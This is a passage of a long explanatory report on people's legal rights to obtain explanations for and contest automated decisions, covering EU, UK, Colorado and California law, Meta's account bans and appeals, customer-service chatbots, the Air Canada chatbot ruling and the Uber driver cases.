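Marta needs to know the grounds for a decision to contest it. Article 15 of the GDPR lets people make an access request, a legal demand for the personal data an organisation holds about them. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. The first copy is free. The organisation normally has a month to answer, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

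In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice explained what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her financially unreliable. The credit agency refused to explain the result, partly because of trade secrets. The court required it to describe, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

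BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European federation of consumer groups, stresses that the explanation must be detailed enough for the person to use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision. "Our system detected irregular activity" would therefore not satisfy the court, because Marta could not answer it. She would need to know about the 50-metre limit and which 11 deliveries had counted against her.

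The court also ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Teachers in Houston and benefit recipients in Idaho had to sue before anyone weighed these interests in their cases.

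The court also suggested that a company might satisfy the law by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. That could help the person get a different result in future, but it may not reveal any grounds for an objection.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the harm they could do. Its Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and deciding who is entitled to public benefits.

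Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation from a deployer that bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so a manager's signature on Marta's closure would not remove her right to an explanation.

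The right under Article 86 does not cover AI that manages critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, and EU or national law can restrict it. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated decisions. Most importantly, it entitles people only to an explanation and does not oblige the deployer to hear their reply or reconsider the decision.

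BEUC argues that courts should read "meaningful" in Article 86 as they read it in the GDPR. It also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give prompt reasons when they refuse an explanation. The proposals are sensible, but they are a consumer lobby's recommendations for future guidelines and do not bind deployers.

Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The complainant does not have to be the subject of a decision, so Marta's neighbour or a trade union could complain. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. The GDPR is stronger on this point, because a complainant can take a data-protection authority to court if it has neither dealt with the complaint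 nor reported on its progress within three months.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, postponing the rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* had reported these dates from the negotiations. The European Parliament approved the changes in June, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026), and they took effect in July.

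Article 85 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but for now a complaint can concern only the rules already in force, such as the ban on certain forms of social scoring. Article 86 formally appears to have the same start date, because it is in the Act's chapter on remedies rather than the chapter on high-risk systems, which the EU postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a deployer can argue that it owes nobody an explanation before then. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them also starts in December 2027, so few people would know to ask.

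The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The EU has adopted the amendments to the AI Act. Those to the GDPR were pending in December 2026, so its Articles 15 and 22 still applied in their original form.

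The Commission wants to change Article 22 in two ways. First, the article would list the conditions under which deployers may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. But the three conditions would stay the same, and a decision that met none of them would still be unlawful. The new wording might influence how judges decide doubtful cases, but its direct effect looks small.

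The second change matters more. At present, a person can argue that automation was not necessary for a contract because a human could have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, a decision could count as necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A lender whose staff could easily assess 30 applications a day could use software for all of them. Applicants would lose one of their better arguments against this, though they would keep the right to contest the result afterwards.

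The Commission proposes a new ground for refusing an access request or charging for it, which would apply if the person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The organisation would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive. In its explanatory text, the Commission adds that organisations should regard overly broad requests as excessive.

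The proposal would be a real change from *FT v DW* (2023), in which the Court of Justice decided that a patient could have a free first copy of her dental records even though she wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. But a legal commentary on Mondaq called the proposal's practical effect speculative, because the organisation would still have to show that the request was unfounded or excessive.

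#### The case for simplification

The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure does not separate out the savings from changes to Article 22 or access requests, and the Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment.

Business groups argue, in a paper on the website of the Czech industry confederation, SPCR (2026), that the current uncertainty discourages both compliance and innovation, and that an explicit list of legal grounds would fit better with the AI Act. Companies do have to guess when a court will consider automation "necessary". Some people also misuse access requests. The Commission's examples include someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, and someone who hopes to be refused so they can demand compensation.

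#### Testing the proposal against past cases

The European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to Europe's trade unions, examined how the Commission's amendments could affect workers. The researchers, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, took four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement by a regulator or a successful claim, and asked how each might have gone if the amendments had been in force (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*).

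In one case, Uber drivers used access requests to learn how the company's software matched, priced and rated them. Under the amendments, Uber could have argued that they were collecting evidence for an employment dispute, which is not a data-protection purpose. The drivers might have needed narrower requests or a lawyer to obtain records the company already held. In a related case about accounts closed for suspected fraud, Uber could have argued that automated detection was necessary for its contracts, even though a person could have made the decision.

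The study gives good reasons to think some claims would become harder. It cannot show that the workers would have lost, because that depends on how judges would have read the new wording. Four successful cases are also little evidence of how often employers receive abusive requests, the problem the Commission says it wants to solve. The study tested the Commission's version, which EU governments have since rewritten.

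#### The Council's version

The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, left out the new structure for Article 22 in early 2026. EDRi welcomed the omission in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restores the statement that people have a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its explanatory text keeps the idea that a deployer may automate a decision a human could have made. If the final text keeps it too, the trade union study's concern about Uber's fraud checks will still apply.

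The May draft is more favourable to people making access requests. The organisation would have to demonstrate that the person had an "abusive intention", and repeated requests would not automatically be excessive. Using a request to gather evidence for a dispute would no longer be suspect in itself. But the draft's examples of abuse include requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer would probably try to use that phrase against a worker who is suing it.

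The governments agreed on a final negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and its wording may differ from the May draft. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the position would make unfounded or excessive access requests easier to refuse, but that the Council's announcement did not say how much easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that Ireland, which led the talks, presented the position as a way to cut compliance costs and make Europe more competitive.

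The October position also strengthens the right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR. People can already object to the use of their data when an organisation relies on its own "legitimate interests" or on a public task. The organisation must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. Cornelißen writes that the Council would apply this right to all processing of personal data by AI, whatever the legal basis. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a right to object to the use of a system, although it covers only the objector's own data.

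#### Parliament's stage

Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too. In June 2026, two of its committees published a joint draft report that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex, 2026). Members then tabled more than 1,000 amendments. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, as weakening privacy.

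The camps in Parliament still disagreed widely in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Rudl expects a position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on one text.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. They loosen the restrictions more than the Commission's proposal would. An organisation no longer needs a contract, a law or the person's explicit consent to automate a significant decision. It can rely on almost any lawful reason for using the data, including its own legitimate interests. The older restrictions still apply to sensitive data.

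In exchange, the organisation must give people information about significant automated decisions it has made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If Marta lived in Britain, she would therefore struggle to argue that the platform should not have automated the closure at all. Her right to dispute it afterwards would be much the same as in the EU, and she could complain to the data-protection regulator or go to court.

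The Act applies these safeguards only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could widen or narrow the right without a new Act of Parliament.

The Act also says that an organisation answering an access request has to make only a "reasonable and proportionate" search for the data, a rule that codifies earlier case law. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to provide a way to complain to them about their handling of personal data, and to acknowledge complaints within 30 days. That should help people who cannot find anyone to contact. But the duty concerns breaches of data-protection law, so a driver whose only objection is that the 50-metre limit is poorly chosen may get little more than an acknowledgement.

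### Colorado's right to review

The United States has no general federal right to contest an automated decision. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the old duties to manage and assess risk and gives people more rights to information and review, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

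The law covers decisions about education, jobs, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, among others. It applies when software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. A tool that ranks job applicants can therefore fall under the law even though a manager makes the choice. The law does not cover spreadsheets without machine learning or tools that only summarise information for a human reviewer.

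Deployers must announce the use of such software in advance, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the result is bad for the person, such as a refusal or a seriously worse price or salary, the deployer must explain the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The person can then ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data and to have the decision reconsidered by someone with authority to override it.

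There are two large qualifications. First, the deployer has to provide human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender that refused 20,000 applications a month and paid $30 for each review would spend $600,000 a month reviewing every refusal, but only $12,000 if 2% of those applicants asked for a review. The lender would have reason to cite the larger figure. Second, people can correct facts but cannot require the deployer to correct a prediction or score. A driver could fix a wrong address, for instance, while the fraud probability calculated from it stayed on file.

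The law also has wide exemptions. It generally treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms, and it exempts most healthcare organisations from most of its requirements. It does not cover some uses of software to prevent fraud or verify identity. The platform closed Marta's account on suspicion of fraud, so she might have no rights under this law.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and people cannot sue under it. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company generally gets 60 days to do so before any enforcement. This grace period does not apply to knowing or repeated violations, and it ends in 2030.

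The law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit could delay it. Elon Musk's company x.AI sued over the earlier law, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on x.AI's request for an injunction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, x.AI indicated in May that it would file a new request against the replacement.

### California's opt-out

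California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. Employees, job applicants and independent contractors have the same rights as customers. The rules do not apply to government agencies, most non-profit organisations, or smaller businesses that do not trade heavily in personal data.

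A business must give notice before it uses the software, and explain to anyone who asks the software's logic and its role in a decision. It must also let people opt out of the automated decision. On its face, this opt-out right is stronger than the rights in Colorado and Britain, because people can refuse the software before it does any damage.

The rules allow a business to replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose this, since an appeals desk handles only the people who complain, while an opt-out requires a second way of deciding. Someone who would have opted out of the software must instead wait for an unfavorable decision, understand the reason for it and write to the company. People drop out at every such step, as in the invented figures for Marta's platform. The rules also exempt some hiring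 decisions and the allocation of work and pay from the opt-out, if the software serves only that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce these rules. Individuals can complain to either office but cannot sue a business for refusing an opt-out or an appeal.

### Where the rights run out

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can get | Who can enforce it |
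|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Fully automated and significant | Explanation, human intervention, chance to contest | The person in court; data-protection authorities |
| AI Act, Article 85 | No individual decision needed | Complaint that the authority must take into account | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Fully or partly automated, using a high-risk system | Explanation | Mainly market surveillance authorities |
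| UK 2025 Act | Fully automated and significant | Information, human intervention, chance to contest | The person in court; the data-protection regulator |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Fully or partly automated, in listed fields | Explanation, correction of facts, review if commercially reasonable | Attorney general |
| California's rules | Without real human involvement, in listed fields | Explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal | Privacy agency; attorney general |

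#### Decisions that are only partly automated

The GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules give deployers an incentive to add superficial human review. If an employee looks at each recommendation and clicks "confirm", the deployer can argue that the decision is no longer automated and that the right to contest it no longer applies. Courts and regulators can reject a token reviewer, but the person affected rarely knows what the reviewer did, and in a fraud case the platform holds that evidence.

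Colorado's law and Article 86 of the AI Act avoid this problem by basing the right on whether the software influenced the decision. Software influences a great many decisions, and reviewing all of them would be expensive, which helps to explain Colorado's long list of exemptions and the AI Act's short list of high-risk uses. Colorado also has an older privacy law that lets people opt out of some profiling. A company may refuse that opt-out if a human was sufficiently involved in the decision, so an employee's involvement can limit a person's rights under the privacy law but not under the newer one.

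#### Groups and rules

All of these laws except Article 85 deal with one person and one decision at a time. Suppose 1,000 drivers use their GDPR rights after losing their accounts. Each could receive an explanation and a human review, but none would be entitled to the figures on the other 999, which they would need to challenge the 50-metre limit.

European law gives people some ways to object as a group. Non-profit organisations can bring GDPR complaints on behalf of people who ask them to, and in some countries they can act without being asked. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions over breaches of the GDPR and the AI Act. These complaints and actions still need evidence about how the system treats people as a group, which a regulator can demand from the company. Separate EU laws on online platforms and platform work add some duties towards users and workers.

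#### Rights that only a regulator can enforce

A Coloradan whose lender ignores a request for review can report the lender to the attorney general, but nothing further happens if the attorney general has more urgent cases. Justice Cavanagh's complaint in the Michigan benefits case about rights that nobody can enforce fits this situation fairly well. Legislators have reasons to leave enforcement to one regulator. Private lawsuits can be costly for companies that made a minor mistake, and one regulator is likely to apply a new law more consistently than many courts would.

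Regulators can also go to court even if the person harmed has accepted an arbitration clause or class-action waiver, an advantage that matters particularly in the United States. A driver who has lost $400 and whose contract forbids joint claims may have a better chance with a busy attorney general than with an individual claim that is not worth pursuing.

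## What can users do when a service decides against them automatically?

A user who loses an account usually starts with the company's own appeal form, whatever rights the law provides. Ryan (not his real name), a former teacher in London, did this in May 2025 after Instagram banned him for allegedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* reports that he spent a month appealing and that in June a human moderator apparently checked the case and confirmed the accusation. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised for getting it wrong.

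Hours after the BBC asked about the case, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, banned Ryan from both. He got Facebook back two days later, but not Instagram. Meta did not comment, so it is unclear whether the second ban repeated the first mistake. Ryan said he was afraid the police would knock on his door.

### The accusation and the notice

Meta's notices usually named a policy but not the post that had broken it. Lucia, a 21-year-old Texan who hopes to work in juvenile justice, faced the same accusation as Ryan. She could only guess that the software had misjudged the age of a friend, also 21, in a photograph of the two of them in bikini tops. She couldn't explain the photograph to Meta without knowing whether it was the problem.

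Some people got even less information. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes how the Berlin journalist Fran Soza Martínez lost the Instagram accounts of a podcast and an equipment-lending project because Meta had closed the Facebook account linked to them. Meta's email gave no specific reason for closing the Facebook account.

The user may not have done what the service accuses them of. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost the accounts over alleged child-exploitation material. A paramedic near Calgary told CTV News that being labelled this way was worse than losing social media.

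More than 500 people contacted the BBC about bans in 2025. A petition against them had over 36,000 signatures that August and over 60,000 by July 2026. Meta admitted wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. Many people are angry, but these figures don't show how many bans were wrong, because anyone can sign a petition and some of the people protesting may have broken the rules. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children, and few people would want it to delay such removals.

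### The appeal

Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal, with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta marked their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." The New York Times told their story in an investigation in July 2026.

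Other appeals ended faster or went unanswered for months. A reader of AARP, the US organisation for older people, received a permanent ban within minutes of appealing. Talon Doak, a Calgary DJ, had waited about 130 days for an answer and missed the chance to promote his summer shows. When Soza Martínez opened the appeal link, Meta's site showed that his documents were being checked, though he had not submitted any.

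It is hard to tell whether a person considers these appeals. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely more on AI to enforce its rules, but that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against account closures. On a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta goes further and promises that people make the final decision. The Next Web reports that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including some who did this work. When Ströbele Romero asked whether a person was guaranteed to review an appeal, Meta did not answer. A reply within minutes suggests that software decided the appeal, although a hurried employee could reply that quickly too. Ryan's first appeal apparently did reach a person, but it still failed.

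Some users pay to reach a person. Meta promises access to support staff to those who subscribe to Meta Verified. After Meta took down the Instagram page of PRAZZLE Arts, a Hamburg arts platform, its founder, Ann Austin, subscribed on both Instagram and Facebook to get that access. She spoke once to a person, who couldn't help.

Meta also created and funds an Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions independently, but the board cannot take appeals from users who have lost accounts. Meta itself referred the board's first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The board upheld the ban because the user had posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta had picked a case in which the ban was plainly justified, so the ruling settles little for people like Lucia.

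But more than 750 people sent comments on the case, many of them saying that Meta had banned them without a reason they understood or had refused their appeal within moments. The board responded with principles for the whole industry. It wrote that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process. It also said that users should be able to give written reasons, and that companies should prioritise human review for borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a ban. The board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

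The board also criticised the range of penalties. Instagram can stop a user from broadcasting live or close the account for good, but it has no penalty in between. If Instagram made an account read-only for a month instead of closing it, a wrong decision would do much less harm while the user appealed.

### Reinstatement after a journalist calls

Lucia got her account back, without an explanation, about seven hours after the BBC mentioned her case to Meta's press office. Yassmine Boussihmed, who owns a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost the shop's account in April 2025 and recovered it the week the BBC asked about it. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times intervened.

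Meta can therefore reconsider a ban within a day, and someone there has the authority to reverse it. The press office can reach that person more reliably than users can through the appeal form. Journalists choose people who look innocent, so the bans they get reversed are weak evidence about the average appeal. These reversals do show that the official process had failed to correct some clear mistakes.

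The journalist in the Oversight Board case had the opposite problem. She wanted Meta to act against an account that was threatening her, and succeeded only by complaining to employees she knew. The board pointed out that anyone without such contacts would have had no recourse. If a company handles complaints like hers faster by banning accounts more quickly, it will also ban more people like Ryan unless it improves its appeals.

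Meta disputes that its software makes worse decisions than people do. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that its newer tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that older tools had issued all five bans the Times raised. Meta reported a larger improvement in an earlier test on sexual solicitation, with over 60% fewer mistakes and twice as many violations caught.

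A 13% lower error rate would not prevent most wrongful bans. Suppose human staff close a million accounts a year and are wrong about 5% of them, or 50,000. Software with a 13% lower error rate would be wrong about 4.35%. If it also closed 10% more accounts, it would wrongly ban 47,850 people, only about 4% fewer. The 13% figure also depends on how Meta counts mistakes. If it counted only bans it later reversed, refusing more appeals would make the software look more accurate. Even if the five bans came from older tools, that would not explain why it took a newspaper to get some of them reversed.

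### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

Hanson's business is in Portugal, so she should have stronger rights than Ryan or Lucia. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, regulates how online platforms moderate content and accounts in the EU. It gives users a three-stage route for challenging decisions, whether made by people or software.

Article 17 deals with the notice. A platform that closes an account for breaking the law or its own terms must give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons, at the latest when the closure takes effect. It has to include:

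- the facts behind the decision;
- any use of automation in detecting the problem or deciding the case;
- the law or contract term that the user allegedly broke, and why the platform thinks so;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

A notice that says only "You violated our guidelines" doesn't meet this standard. Meta told Ströbele Romero that it gives reasons as the DSA requires, but she reports that its notices often mention only "a" guideline, without saying which one.

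Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform for free. If the complaint shows that the ban was unjustified, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Otherwise, it must explain its decision and tell the user what options remain. The text, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions and forbids making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

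As in the GDPR, the word "solely" allows token human involvement, such as one qualified person supervising software that rejects thousands of complaints a day. Hanson could still go to a dispute body or a court, and Meta had to tell her so. Meta broke Article 20 if its reply to her said only that no further review was possible.

Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. Germany has two, User Rights and Platform Control, according to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, and users can also choose one in another EU country. The user pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds whatever the user paid. A user who loses normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs.

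The body normally has 90 days to decide, and up to 180 for a very complex dispute. Meta must take part in good faith, but the decision isn't binding, so Meta can lose and keep the account closed. The user would still have a written decision from an outsider, which may help in court or with a regulator. The user can also skip this stage and sue straight away.

Under the DSA, a complaint does not generally suspend the platform's decision, so an account can stay closed until the complaint is resolved. A business that earns most of its income in summer could lose that income even if it wins its case in October. Small platforms are mostly exempt from Articles 20 and 21, because running a complaints system would cost them proportionally more.

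#### Enforcement against Meta

In October 2025, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively. According to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, users apparently could not add explanations or evidence to their appeals, so Lucia, for example, could not have sent proof of her friend's age. The finding is a formal accusation that Meta can answer. If the Commission confirms it, the fine can reach 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover.

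Users can also complain to their national regulator. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about platforms that restricted accounts or content without proper reasons. It has opened 26 proceedings, several about the reasons platforms give and how they handle complaints. Regulators aim to change how a platform behaves, so a user who needs an account back quickly will probably do better with a dispute body.

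### What users outside the EU have instead

Ryan lives in London, so the DSA does not help him. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to accept complaints from users they have banned over content they considered illegal, and to act on those complaints appropriately. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Act but does not settle individual disputes, and Britain has no equivalent of Article 21. Ryan could use his right under British data-protection law to contest an automated ban, but Meta could argue that his ban was not automated because a moderator was involved, even though the moderator got his case wrong.

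Americans mostly depend on what the platform offers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from many lawsuits over moderation. Rodney's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission could have added evidence for a case against Meta, but the agency doesn't restore accounts. Some locked-out users have sued Meta in small claims courts, which are cheap and don't require a lawyer. Engadget reported in 2024 that several got their accounts back this way, in some cases because the lawsuit reached someone at Meta who could investigate.

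Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which couldn't solve the problem. She had no way to tell her contacts that she hadn't blocked them.

Users anywhere can prepare for a wrongful ban by downloading their photographs and keeping important contacts outside the service. This limits the damage but does not help them contest the ban.

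### Chatbots with no exit to a person

Customer-service chatbots can trap users without anyone deciding to refuse them. A typical chatbot matches each message to a preset type of problem, then gives an answer or takes an action the company allows, such as resetting a password. If it cannot lift a ban, it may suggest a help page instead. The page has instructions to log in, which a banned user can't do, or to contact support, which opens the chatbot again. Rewording the request leads to the same page, and perhaps no employee will ever hear of the problem.

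The company may not notice, because it often measures a chatbot by the share of conversations that end without an employee taking over. Suppose 1,000 people contact a chatbot. It solves 700 problems, 200 people give up, and employees take over the other 100 conversations. By this measure, the chatbot successfully handled 90% of the conversations, including the 200 in which people gave up.

For simple problems, a chatbot may well be better than a telephone queue. Meta says its support assistant typically replies in under five seconds, works around the clock and can explain why content was removed. It also says most people who gave feedback had a good experience. But people who are locked out and find no help may be less likely to leave feedback, so the feedback is weak evidence about their experience.

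Giving the chatbot more power would let it solve more problems, but attackers could misuse that power. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. A chatbot that can restore an account needs a reliable way to tell the owner from a thief. Without one, the company still needs an employee who can check the person's identity.

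#### The Air Canada ruling

A chatbot can also make a mistake that the company then refuses to correct. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets, flew, and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

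Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, and an Air Canada employee admitted that the wording was misleading. The airline still wouldn't pay the difference, so Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the airline's suggestion that a chatbot might be responsible for its own actions a "remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of a website against another.

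The ruling held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake, but other courts do not have to follow it. Because it concerned false information, it also does not give anyone a right to speak to an employee. Moffatt won because a cheap tribunal was available and a screenshot proved what the chatbot had written. A customer who closed the window without saving the conversation would have had a much harder case.

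### Laws that give a right to reach a person

The DSA contains a weak version of such a right. Article 12, as described in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online services to let users contact them directly and rapidly, by means that do "not solely rely on automated tools", so a chatbot alone isn't enough. But Article 12 does not require the person who answers to have any authority over accounts.

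Spain has gone further with a customer-service law, Ley 10/2025, that took effect in December 2025. It covers large companies and many providers of basic services, such as energy and telecommunications. These companies may not use automated answering as their only means of contact, and they must connect customers to a person on request. On average, they must answer 95% of calls asking for a person in under three minutes. Companies have until late December 2026 to adapt, so it is too early to know whether the law works.

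A narrower EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which countries had to apply from June 2026, lets consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a person before they sign a contract. After signing, they can do so only in justified cases. In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill from July 2025, would make companies disclose the use of AI in customer service and transfer callers on request to a person in the country. The bill includes the location requirement because it is partly a jobs bill.

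These laws raise costs, and customers with simple questions may pay for staff they don't need. The laws also do more to guarantee that customers can talk to a person than that their problem gets fixed. Austin reached a person at Meta, but a right to reach that person again would not have restored her page.

### When the deployer is an AI company

AI companies decide against their users in two ways. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can refuse a request, and the company can suspend the user's account.

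OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their assistants should behave, including when they refuse a request. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what Claude will discuss. Whatever the restrictions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information or point to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, and it should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

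Suppose a shop uses Claude for customer service and forbids it to discuss refunds for orders more than 60 days old. A customer asks for a refund on day 70. If Claude follows its constitution, it tells her that it can't help with this refund, so she knows to stop rephrasing the question. The constitution does not require the shop to give her anyone else to ask.

OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency and care. Earlier versions told the assistant to be open about not complying with a request, even if it had to keep the reason private. The new version relies more on the model's judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. That may help in those situations, but it gives users less exact wording to cite when an assistant evades a question.

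Neither document creates an appeal process. A user who thinks a refusal was a mistake can rephrase the request, try a competitor's assistant or click a feedback button. For most refusals this is enough, because asking again takes a minute.

A suspension is more serious, since the user may lose past conversations, paid features and any software that relies on the account. The companies use automated tools to look for misuse such as fraud or attempts to build weapons, and these tools can wrongly flag legitimate work, such as a security researcher's test of an attack on her own network. OpenAI and Anthropic let suspended users appeal to the company, but their documents about the assistants' behaviour do not set out how staff should decide those appeals.

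The DSA may not help the researcher either. Articles 20 and 21 let users complain to an online platform, which can't leave the decision to software alone, and take the dispute to an outside body. But online platforms are services that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant isn't public. She may not have these rights unless the assistant also publishes what users make with it. If she is in the EU and software alone suspended her, she could try Article 22 of the GDPR instead, though losing an account might not be significant enough.

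## What can workers contest?

A driver who loses an account also loses income. But workers have some advantages over users. Both employment law and data-protection law may protect them, a union may pay for their lawyer, and in some countries employers must consult staff before installing a system. These advantages are smaller for people like Marta, whom the platform may treat as self-employed, and job applicants have almost none.

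### The Uber and Ola cases

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola under the GDPR. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain data about themselves, supported the drivers, most of whom belonged to Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* reports that three drivers in Britain and one in Portugal were contesting Uber's closure of their accounts. Six British drivers wanted data from Uber, and another group wanted data from Ola.

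Uber had closed the four accounts on suspicion of fraud. The drivers argued that software had made the decisions without meaningful human involvement, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. They also said Uber had given them no chance to give their side. The six drivers in the data case asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated their average ratings, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

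Uber answered that people had closed the accounts. Its fraud software applied dozens of rules but only flagged possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then investigated. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* describes.

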